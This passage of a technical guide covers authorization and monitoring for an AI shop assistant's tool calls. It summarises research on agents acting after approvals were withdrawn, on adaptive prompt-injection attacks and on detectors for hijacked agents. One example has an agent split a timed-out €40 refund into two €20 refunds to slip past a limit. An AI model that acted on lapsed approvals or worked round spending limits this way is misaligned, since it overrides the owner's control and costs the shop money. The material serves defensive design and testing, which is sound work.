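| User | Limits that depend on the person | This clerk may refund up to €50 on an order |

The division keeps the service account from being the only safeguard. In AgentCore, for example, each gateway runs under one account that needs enough access for all the tools behind it. If the shop put its order system and payment service behind the same gateway, that account would need access to both, even when a customer only wanted to know where a parcel was. The user and transaction limits would then have to narrow that access for each request.

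AWS also recommends a fixed limit on the service account's permissions, which applies even if someone later writes a careless policy for the agent. It warns against adding permissions whenever the agent gets an access error, because the refusal may have been correct.

For transactions, AWS suggests temporary credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. These are much safer than a permanent key, but an agent can still make many calls in 15 minutes. The shop should also limit what each credential can do and how often it can be used, as AgentCap does.

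### Limits shared between agents

Narrowing each agent's authority doesn't limit what several agents do together. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates the job to two sub-agents, each allowed to buy one item. Both sub-agents stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. AgentCap's rule for child tokens doesn't prevent this on its own, because it compares each child with its parent and doesn't add up the children's calls.

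The solution is to keep one record of the shared limit and have each agent reserve part of it before acting. The system must check what is left and make the reservation in one indivisible step, so that two simultaneous calls can't both reserve the same remaining amount.

Retries can break a limit in the same way. If the payment service doesn't respond in time, the refund may or may not have gone through. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same identifier, so the service recognizes the duplicate. An agent may change its plan instead. For example, after a €40 refund times out, the assistant might try two €20 refunds, which the service would treat as new.

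A reservation prevents this if the host doesn't release it too soon. If the limit is €50 and €40 is still reserved, the assistant has only €10 left, so both €20 refunds fail. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a defence against attacks that use up an agent's resources, applies a similar rule to computing costs. Its gateway records reserved, unconfirmed and settled costs separately, and an unconfirmed cost can block further calls until the system resolves it.

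### Approvals that lapse before the action

An approval can also become outdated before the assistant acts on it. Suppose the manager approves a €120 refund at 10:00 because the return record shows that the parcel came back damaged. At 10:05, warehouse staff correct the record because the damaged parcel belonged to another order. The shop's rule accepts any matching approval from the past 30 minutes, so the assistant could still pay the refund at 10:10.

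Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 published security flaws of this general kind in OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, all since fixed. In five, something changed after the approval. In OpenClaw, for instance, someone could rewrite a script after the user had approved running it. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the program did. For example, a program could run a command with arguments that the approval screen didn't show. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so they show how such failures happen but not how common they are.

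Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service carrying out an action check its authorization at the moment the action takes effect. The service must find one complete justification, which has up to five parts:

- an approval that is still in force
- the facts the approval relied on, which must still be true
- any earlier steps that had to finish first
- an exact match between the approved action and the requested one
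- evidence that nobody has cancelled the task

A single justification must meet every condition for an action. Suppose the manager approves a refund when the order record is at version 7. The record changes to version 8, and the manager approves the refund again but then withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still in force, and the second matches the current record. A program that checked these two conditions separately would pay the refund, although no valid approval covers the current version of the order.

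Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents themselves notice such changes. Five models worked on 18 tasks with instructions to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized change.

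| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter blocked the rest. Without a signal, the agent could not detect 22 of the 36 changes, so those failures aren't evidence of a fault in the models. But GPT-5.6 Sol also made unauthorized changes in 8 of the 14 cases where its ordinary tools could have revealed the problem. The status tool helped only if a model used it, and only GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always did.

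A model can't catch a change made after its last turn, however careful it is. LangChain's approval feature shows a person the proposed call, waits for an answer and then runs the call without checking again. In 23 runs, the owner changed something during that wait, and LangChain carried out all 28 outdated writes. With Santos-Grueiro's check added, the system refused all 28.

In another experiment, coding agents built with OpenHands fixed a bug and were due to publish the result, but the owner withdrew permission just before the publishing step. When the service checked only that the code was the right version, agents using the three strongest models published anyway in all 12 runs. When the service also checked the approval, they did not publish the result there in any of the 12 runs. In 11 of these runs with the added check, the agent then published to a test site for which it had separate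 permission, as its instructions allowed.

The zeros are expected by design, since the service applies the same rule the researcher used to score the results. The more useful finding is that agents often recovered after a refusal and finished the job in a permitted way.

Checking at the last moment is harder when one service holds the approval and another carries out the action. In 300 runs with two such services, checking only the version of the target record missed every withdrawn approval. Rereading the approval just before acting caught withdrawals made before the reread but missed later ones. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. The approval service issues it, and the target service uses it up in the same step that makes the change.

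The reservation method stopped every unauthorized change and still allowed actions with a fresh approval. The full system added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds, compared with a simpler way of authorizing the same reservations. The method doesn't suit many agents working on the same record. When 16 agents tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other 15 reservations out of date.

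The shop can't add such a check to another company's payment service, but it can approximate one by keeping approvals and refund totals in one database. In a single step, the host confirms that the approval and the order record are still current, marks the approval as used and reserves the amount. It then sends the refund immediately.

### What revocation can undo

If the manager withdraws an approval, the effect depends on how far the refund has got.

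| State of the €120 refund | What withdrawing the approval does |
|---|---|
| The host hasn't reserved the amount | The host refuses the refund |
| The host has reserved the amount but not sent the refund | The host can cancel the refund and release the amount |
| The host has sent the refund but has no answer | The host won't retry, but the payment may still go through |
| The payment service has paid | Nothing, and the shop has to ask the customer for the money back |

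The unanswered refund needs the most care because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, revoking permission doesn't show whether the original request succeeded. The host has to check with the payment service, and it should count the €120 as spent until it gets an answer.

Revoking access to data has similar limits. If the shop takes `read_customer_record` away from a clerk's session, the assistant can't open more records, but the ones it has already read are still in its context. The host would have to end the session and delete any saved notes to remove those records, and it couldn't recall an email that had already reached a stranger.

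Revocation can also take time to reach every service. A service can verify many kinds of signed token without contacting the issuer, which is fast, but a revoked token keeps working unless the service also checks a current list of revoked tokens. AgentCap's gateway checks for revocation at every call. Santos-Grueiro's reservations have no such check, so once the approval service issues one, it stays valid until it expires, even if the manager then withdraws the approval. A very short lifetime limits this delay. In tests on cloud servers with 16 agents working on different records, a lifetime of 300 milliseconds was long enough for at least 99.69% of actions to finish.

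## Testing the policy and watching it in use

A correct set of rules can still let a customer read another customer's order, for example if the host attaches the wrong customer ID to the call. To find such mistakes, the shop has to try every kind of call from every request source and compare each result with the intended decision.

### Testing every pairing

Six tools and four request sources make 24 pairings. The shop's rules split emails by recipient and refunds by amount, which makes nine operations and 36 pairings.

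| Intended decision | Pairings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 13 | A clerk reads a customer's record |
| Allow on a condition | 2 | A customer reads an order, which must be their own |
| Ask the manager | 4 | A clerk requests a €120 refund |
| Refuse | 17 | The nightly job tries to pay a refund |

The 17 refusals need the most deliberate testing, because normal use may never reveal a rule that allows too much.

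Many pairings need several tests. To test a customer's access to orders, the shop should try the customer's own order and someone else's. For the clerks' refund limit, it should try €50, €50.01, and €40 on an order with €20 already refunded. For the approval rule, it should try a refund with no approval, with an approval for a different total, with one that is 31 minutes old, and with one the host has already used. Visitors who haven't signed in need their own tests too.

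A script should send these calls to the host in place of the model, using a test account for each request source. A real model might not produce a forbidden call, and the test would then pass even if the rule were missing. The script should also call tools that the host has hidden. After each call, it should check a test copy of the payment service or mailbox, because a call can take effect even if it returns an error.

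*Reparo* (2026), a system for generating and checking access policies, scores a policy by the share of test requests that get the expected decision. At the shop, a policy with one mistake would score 35 out of 36, or 97%, even if that mistake let clerks use `run_sql`. The shop should therefore fix every wrong decision before release. *Reparo* also generates the expected decisions independently of the policy. The shop can do the same by having the manager write the table of decisions and the developer write the rules, so that one person's misunderstanding doesn't end up in both.

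Software can write some of the tests, but *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that its test generator handles compound conditions and time limits poorly. The shop's approval rule has both, so a person should write its tests.

### Running the policy without enforcing it

Scripted tests cover only the requests that someone thought of. To see how a rule would affect real requests, the shop can use AgentCore's log-only mode, which evaluates the rule and records the result without acting on it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how to apply this mode to a single rule while the others stay in force, or to the whole gateway. Gateway-wide log-only mode lets every call through, so the shop should use it only in a test system or while another control still protects the live system.

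The most useful figure is the number of requests whose outcome the rule would have changed. According to AWS, if this number stays at zero, enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. But a prohibition with a misspelled condition also produces zero, because it never matches anything. The scripted tests would catch that error.

AgentCore evaluates each trial rule together with the enforced rules but without the other trial rules. Suppose the shop tries out the manager's €2,000 permission and the assistant's €500 prohibition at the same time. The log would show the permission allowing a €600 refund, although the two rules together would block it. The shop therefore has to test such combinations with the script.

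Log-only mode also can't show what the agent would do after a refusal, because the agent never gets one. So the shop should enforce the policy for a few clerks first and watch whether they can finish their work.

If an enforced rule causes trouble, the shop can return it to log-only mode. This is safe if the rule permits an action, because the assistant can then do less. If the rule prohibits an action, the change immediately removes a protection, so the shop should correct the rule instead.

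### Repeating the tests when a tool changes

The shop should repeat the tests whenever a rule, a credential or a tool changes, and tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

A new optional argument can defeat a rule. If the supplier of `send_email` adds a field for hidden copies, a rule that checks only the visible recipients would still allow the message. The host should refuse any argument it doesn't recognize until someone has graded it.

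*Same Name, Different Server* points out that the official MCP registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so the shop can't rely on it to find out when what a tool does has changed. The script should therefore also run on a schedule, even when nobody has announced a change.

Changes can harm ordinary work too. When Liu and colleagues had a language model make realistic changes to 123 servers, the task scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by about 14%. After a change, the shop should rerun ordinary tasks as well as forbidden calls.

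### What to measure

Once the pairings are correct, the shop can give the assistant complete tasks, with and without planted attacks, and record six measures.

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | The share of attacks that cause no forbidden effect |
| False denials | The share of legitimate calls that the system refuses |
| Tasks completed | The share of ordinary tasks that the assistant finishes, with and without the policy |
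| Approvals requested | The number per task, and how many the person refuses |
| Delay | The time added by checks and by waiting for people |
| Unauthorized effects still possible | Forbidden operations that the credentials and checks would accept |

A small error rate per call can become a large one per task. If the system wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate calls, and the errors are independent, a task with 20 legitimate calls has a 33% chance of at least one wrongful refusal (1 − 0.98²⁰).

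The last measure needs a different kind of test. Zhou and Zhang point out that a successful run can leave excessive permissions unused and may never encounter the timeouts or simultaneous requests that expose other faults. A thousand test tasks might never delete an order through `run_sql`, even though the tool's database account allows deletion. A tester should therefore try each credential directly in a copy of the system, delay the payment service's replies and send two refund requests at once.

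Zhou and Zhang also recommend judging a run by its effects and permissions, so that any permitted plan can pass. An assistant that counts late orders by reading each one shouldn't fail just because the tester expected a database query.

### Why fixed attacks aren't enough

A test with fixed attacks shows how a system handles those particular texts, but a real attacker can change the text after each failure and try again. If an attack email works once in 1,000 tries, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), even without learning from the failures.

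Attackers are more dangerous when they can adapt. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that the fixed attacks in early benchmarks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. They tested seven models against automated, adaptive attackers, with all safeguards outside the models switched off. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the strongest attacker in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 tries, but in only 66% when it had up to 320. Against three weaker attackers with 150 tries, the model resisted in every scenario. A resistance score therefore means little unless it is reported with the attacker's strength and number of tries.

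The attackers in that study only had to cause an unrelated tool call, which was often harmless, so the figures don't measure how often real damage would follow. They do show that a system with a perfect score against one attacker can score lower against a better one.

Added defences have the same problem. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some defences that stopped most fixed attacks. The test used 40 cases selected for their vulnerability, so 50% is a poor estimate for attacks in general.

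A failed attempt to break a defence is weak evidence too. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for resisting injections, reports an adaptive attack that made no progress against most of the systems tested. It concludes that a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", since the attack may have been poor.

Checks in ordinary code can be more reliable than a model's own defences. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from models protected in nine different ways. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When a program checked the model's answers before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. However, it is easier for a program to find a known secret than to recognize an unjustified refund.

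The shop's script already represents the worst case for tool calls, because it behaves like a model that an attacker fully controls. If the host refuses a call from the script, no wording in an email can make the same call succeed under the same conditions. The parts that interpret language are weaker, such as the model that sorts emails into "broken" and "not broken". The shop should hire testers for those parts, let them see each result and try again, and record how many attempts they made.

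### A checker that compares calls with a plan

Shavit classified AgentDojo's tools, separating local reads from riskier calls, and used the classification in an auditing system published in November 2026. Before the agent reads anything, a language model turns the user's request and the tool list into a plan. The plan lists the tools the task should need, limits on their arguments, and any order the calls must follow. An ordinary program then checks each call against the plan. A second model reviews calls that fail this check. It is given the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but never the tools' results, which could contain an injection.

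Shavit tested the stages on 76 AgentDojo tasks by replaying recorded runs of GPT-4o. In the table, an attack counts as successful if the system misses its first harmful call, not counting local reads. "Flagged" means that at least one call in an ordinary task failed a check. "Blocked" covers the tasks in which a call used a tool outside the plan or came too early. The program refuses such calls outright.

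| Checks in use | Attack success | Ordinary tasks flagged | Ordinary tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Planned tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools, arguments and order, local reads exempt | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |
| Tools and arguments, local reads exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

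The list of planned tools provided most of the protection. Also checking the order of steps stopped few more attacks but nearly doubled the share of blocked tasks, because agents often take legitimate steps in an unexpected order. Exempting local reads reduced false alarms without letting more attacks reach a harmful step.

Shavit tested the second model on one of the three sets of plans behind these averages. With tool and argument checks in place and local reads exempt, the model cleared 7 of 28 legitimate calls that the program had flagged and none of 226 harmful ones. This lowered the share of tasks flagged from 27.6% to 21.1% and the share blocked from 9.2% to 7.9%, while attack success stayed at 5.3%. Each review took about 3.6 seconds, compared with a few millionths of a second for the program's check.

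AgentDojo's own tool filter, a simpler defence, did nearly as well. In this defence, a model selects the relevant tools at the start. With the filter in place, 6.5% of attacks succeeded, and the number of completed tasks didn't fall.

Replaying old runs can't show whether an agent would get around a refusal or finish its task another way. Shavit also didn't test adaptive attacks. In a small live trial with GPT-5.2, all 20 attacks failed even without the checker, so the trial couldn't show any benefit from it. The figures measure protection for an older agent that was easier to fool.

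### What 209 refusals a day mean

False alarms matter even more in daily use than in these tests, because attacks are much rarer. Suppose the shop's assistant makes 10,000 calls a day, 10 of them unauthorized, and a checker stops 95% of the unauthorized calls but wrongly refuses 2% of the rest.

| | Calls | Refused | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 199.8 | 9,790.2 |
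| Total | 10,000 | 209.3 | 9,790.7 |

The checker refuses about 209 calls a day, and only about 9.5 of those refusals, or 4.5%, are correct. Catching every unauthorized call would raise this share only to 4.8%. For half of the refusals to be correct, the false denial rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same effect in programs that look for hijacked agents in records of finished sessions. One detector ranked a hijacked session above a legitimate one 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would still raise 12 false alerts for each correct one. At 0.1%, the rate in the shop's example, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. Published tests tend to hide this problem because attacks or other anomalies make up a large share of their cases, between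 16% and 86% in the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined.

The shop therefore shouldn't treat one refusal as proof of an attack. Suspending a clerk or the assistant after a few refusals would mostly interrupt legitimate work. The manager also shouldn't review every refusal, because reviewing 209 a day at two minutes each would take about seven hours and soon lead to careless approvals.

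Refusals by exact rules are best handled separately from refusals by a checker that estimates what the user wanted. If a rule blocks refunds in the web chat and a customer asks for one there, the refusal should stand because the rule is certain. When the checker doubts that a clerk's €40 refund fits the task, the host can show the clerk the order and amount and ask for confirmation. High-risk calls should wait for the manager's approval.

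The shop can also use the checker on fewer calls. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 calls are reads that exact rules already control, and all 10 unauthorized calls are among the other 1,000. If the checker examines only those 1,000, it refuses about 29 calls a day, and 32% of those refusals are correct. It stops as many unauthorized calls as before.

### What the logs must record

To distinguish an attack from a false denial, someone has to be able to reconstruct the decision. Surapani and colleagues list what a log needs, from the original task to the rule that decided the call. For a clerk's €120 refund, the shop's record could look like this:

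| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | The clerk's request to refund order 4127 |
| Requester and channel | The clerk's ID, staff console |
| Chain of delegation | Clerk, then the assistant |
| Call | `issue_refund`, order 4127, €120 |
| Sources of the arguments | Both values from the clerk's message |
| Decision | Allowed by the approval rule, with the rule's version |
| Approval | The manager's ID, the time, and the details shown |
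| Result | Paid, with the payment service's reference |

The log must include refused calls and calls with an unknown outcome. It should also record the version of each tool's definition, so the shop can connect a sudden problem with an update.

An attacker who controls the assistant may try to erase the evidence. Surapani and colleagues recommend storage that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Each record can also contain a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that an altered record no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. At the shop, the database account behind `run_sql` must have no access to the log.

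Complete logs are a risk because they can collect customers' addresses, messages and access tokens in one place. The shop should leave out credentials, store order numbers instead of full customer records where possible, limit who can read the log, and delete old entries on a schedule. Some organisations have less freedom over what they keep, because the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. These systems can include some agents used in employment or essential services.

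### Signs that a policy is too loose or too tight

AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends setting an alarm for sudden increases in refusals and reviewing permissions every three months to remove unused ones. The shop can look for other patterns in the same logs.

| Sign | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has used a permission for three months | Too loose | Remove it, unless a rare task needs it |
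| Many refunds fall just below €50 | Too loose, or someone is avoiding approval | Check the orders and the daily total |
| The assistant uses `run_sql` where `read_order` would do | Too loose | Withdraw `run_sql` for that task |
| The manager approves the same kind of request every time | Too tight, or the manager has stopped reading | Review a sample before writing a narrow permission |
| Clerks issue refunds outside the assistant that it could have handled | Too tight | Find out which refusal stopped them |
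| Staff share the manager's sign-in | Too tight, and now also unsafe | Reset the sign-in and correct the clerks' permissions |

A lack of refusals doesn't prove that the policy is good, since the gateway may be in log-only mode or calls may be reaching a tool by another route. The script can check for these problems by sending a few forbidden calls from a test account every day. If one succeeds, the shop should suspend the tool it reached until someone finds the cause.

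Some attacks produce no refusals. If someone takes over a clerk's session and makes only requests that clerks are allowed to make, every call matches both the request and the policy. Shavit found that the plan-based checker did no better than chance at detecting such a takeover. The shop has to look for signs of one in its sign-in records, such as a clerk's account being active from a new device outside working hours.
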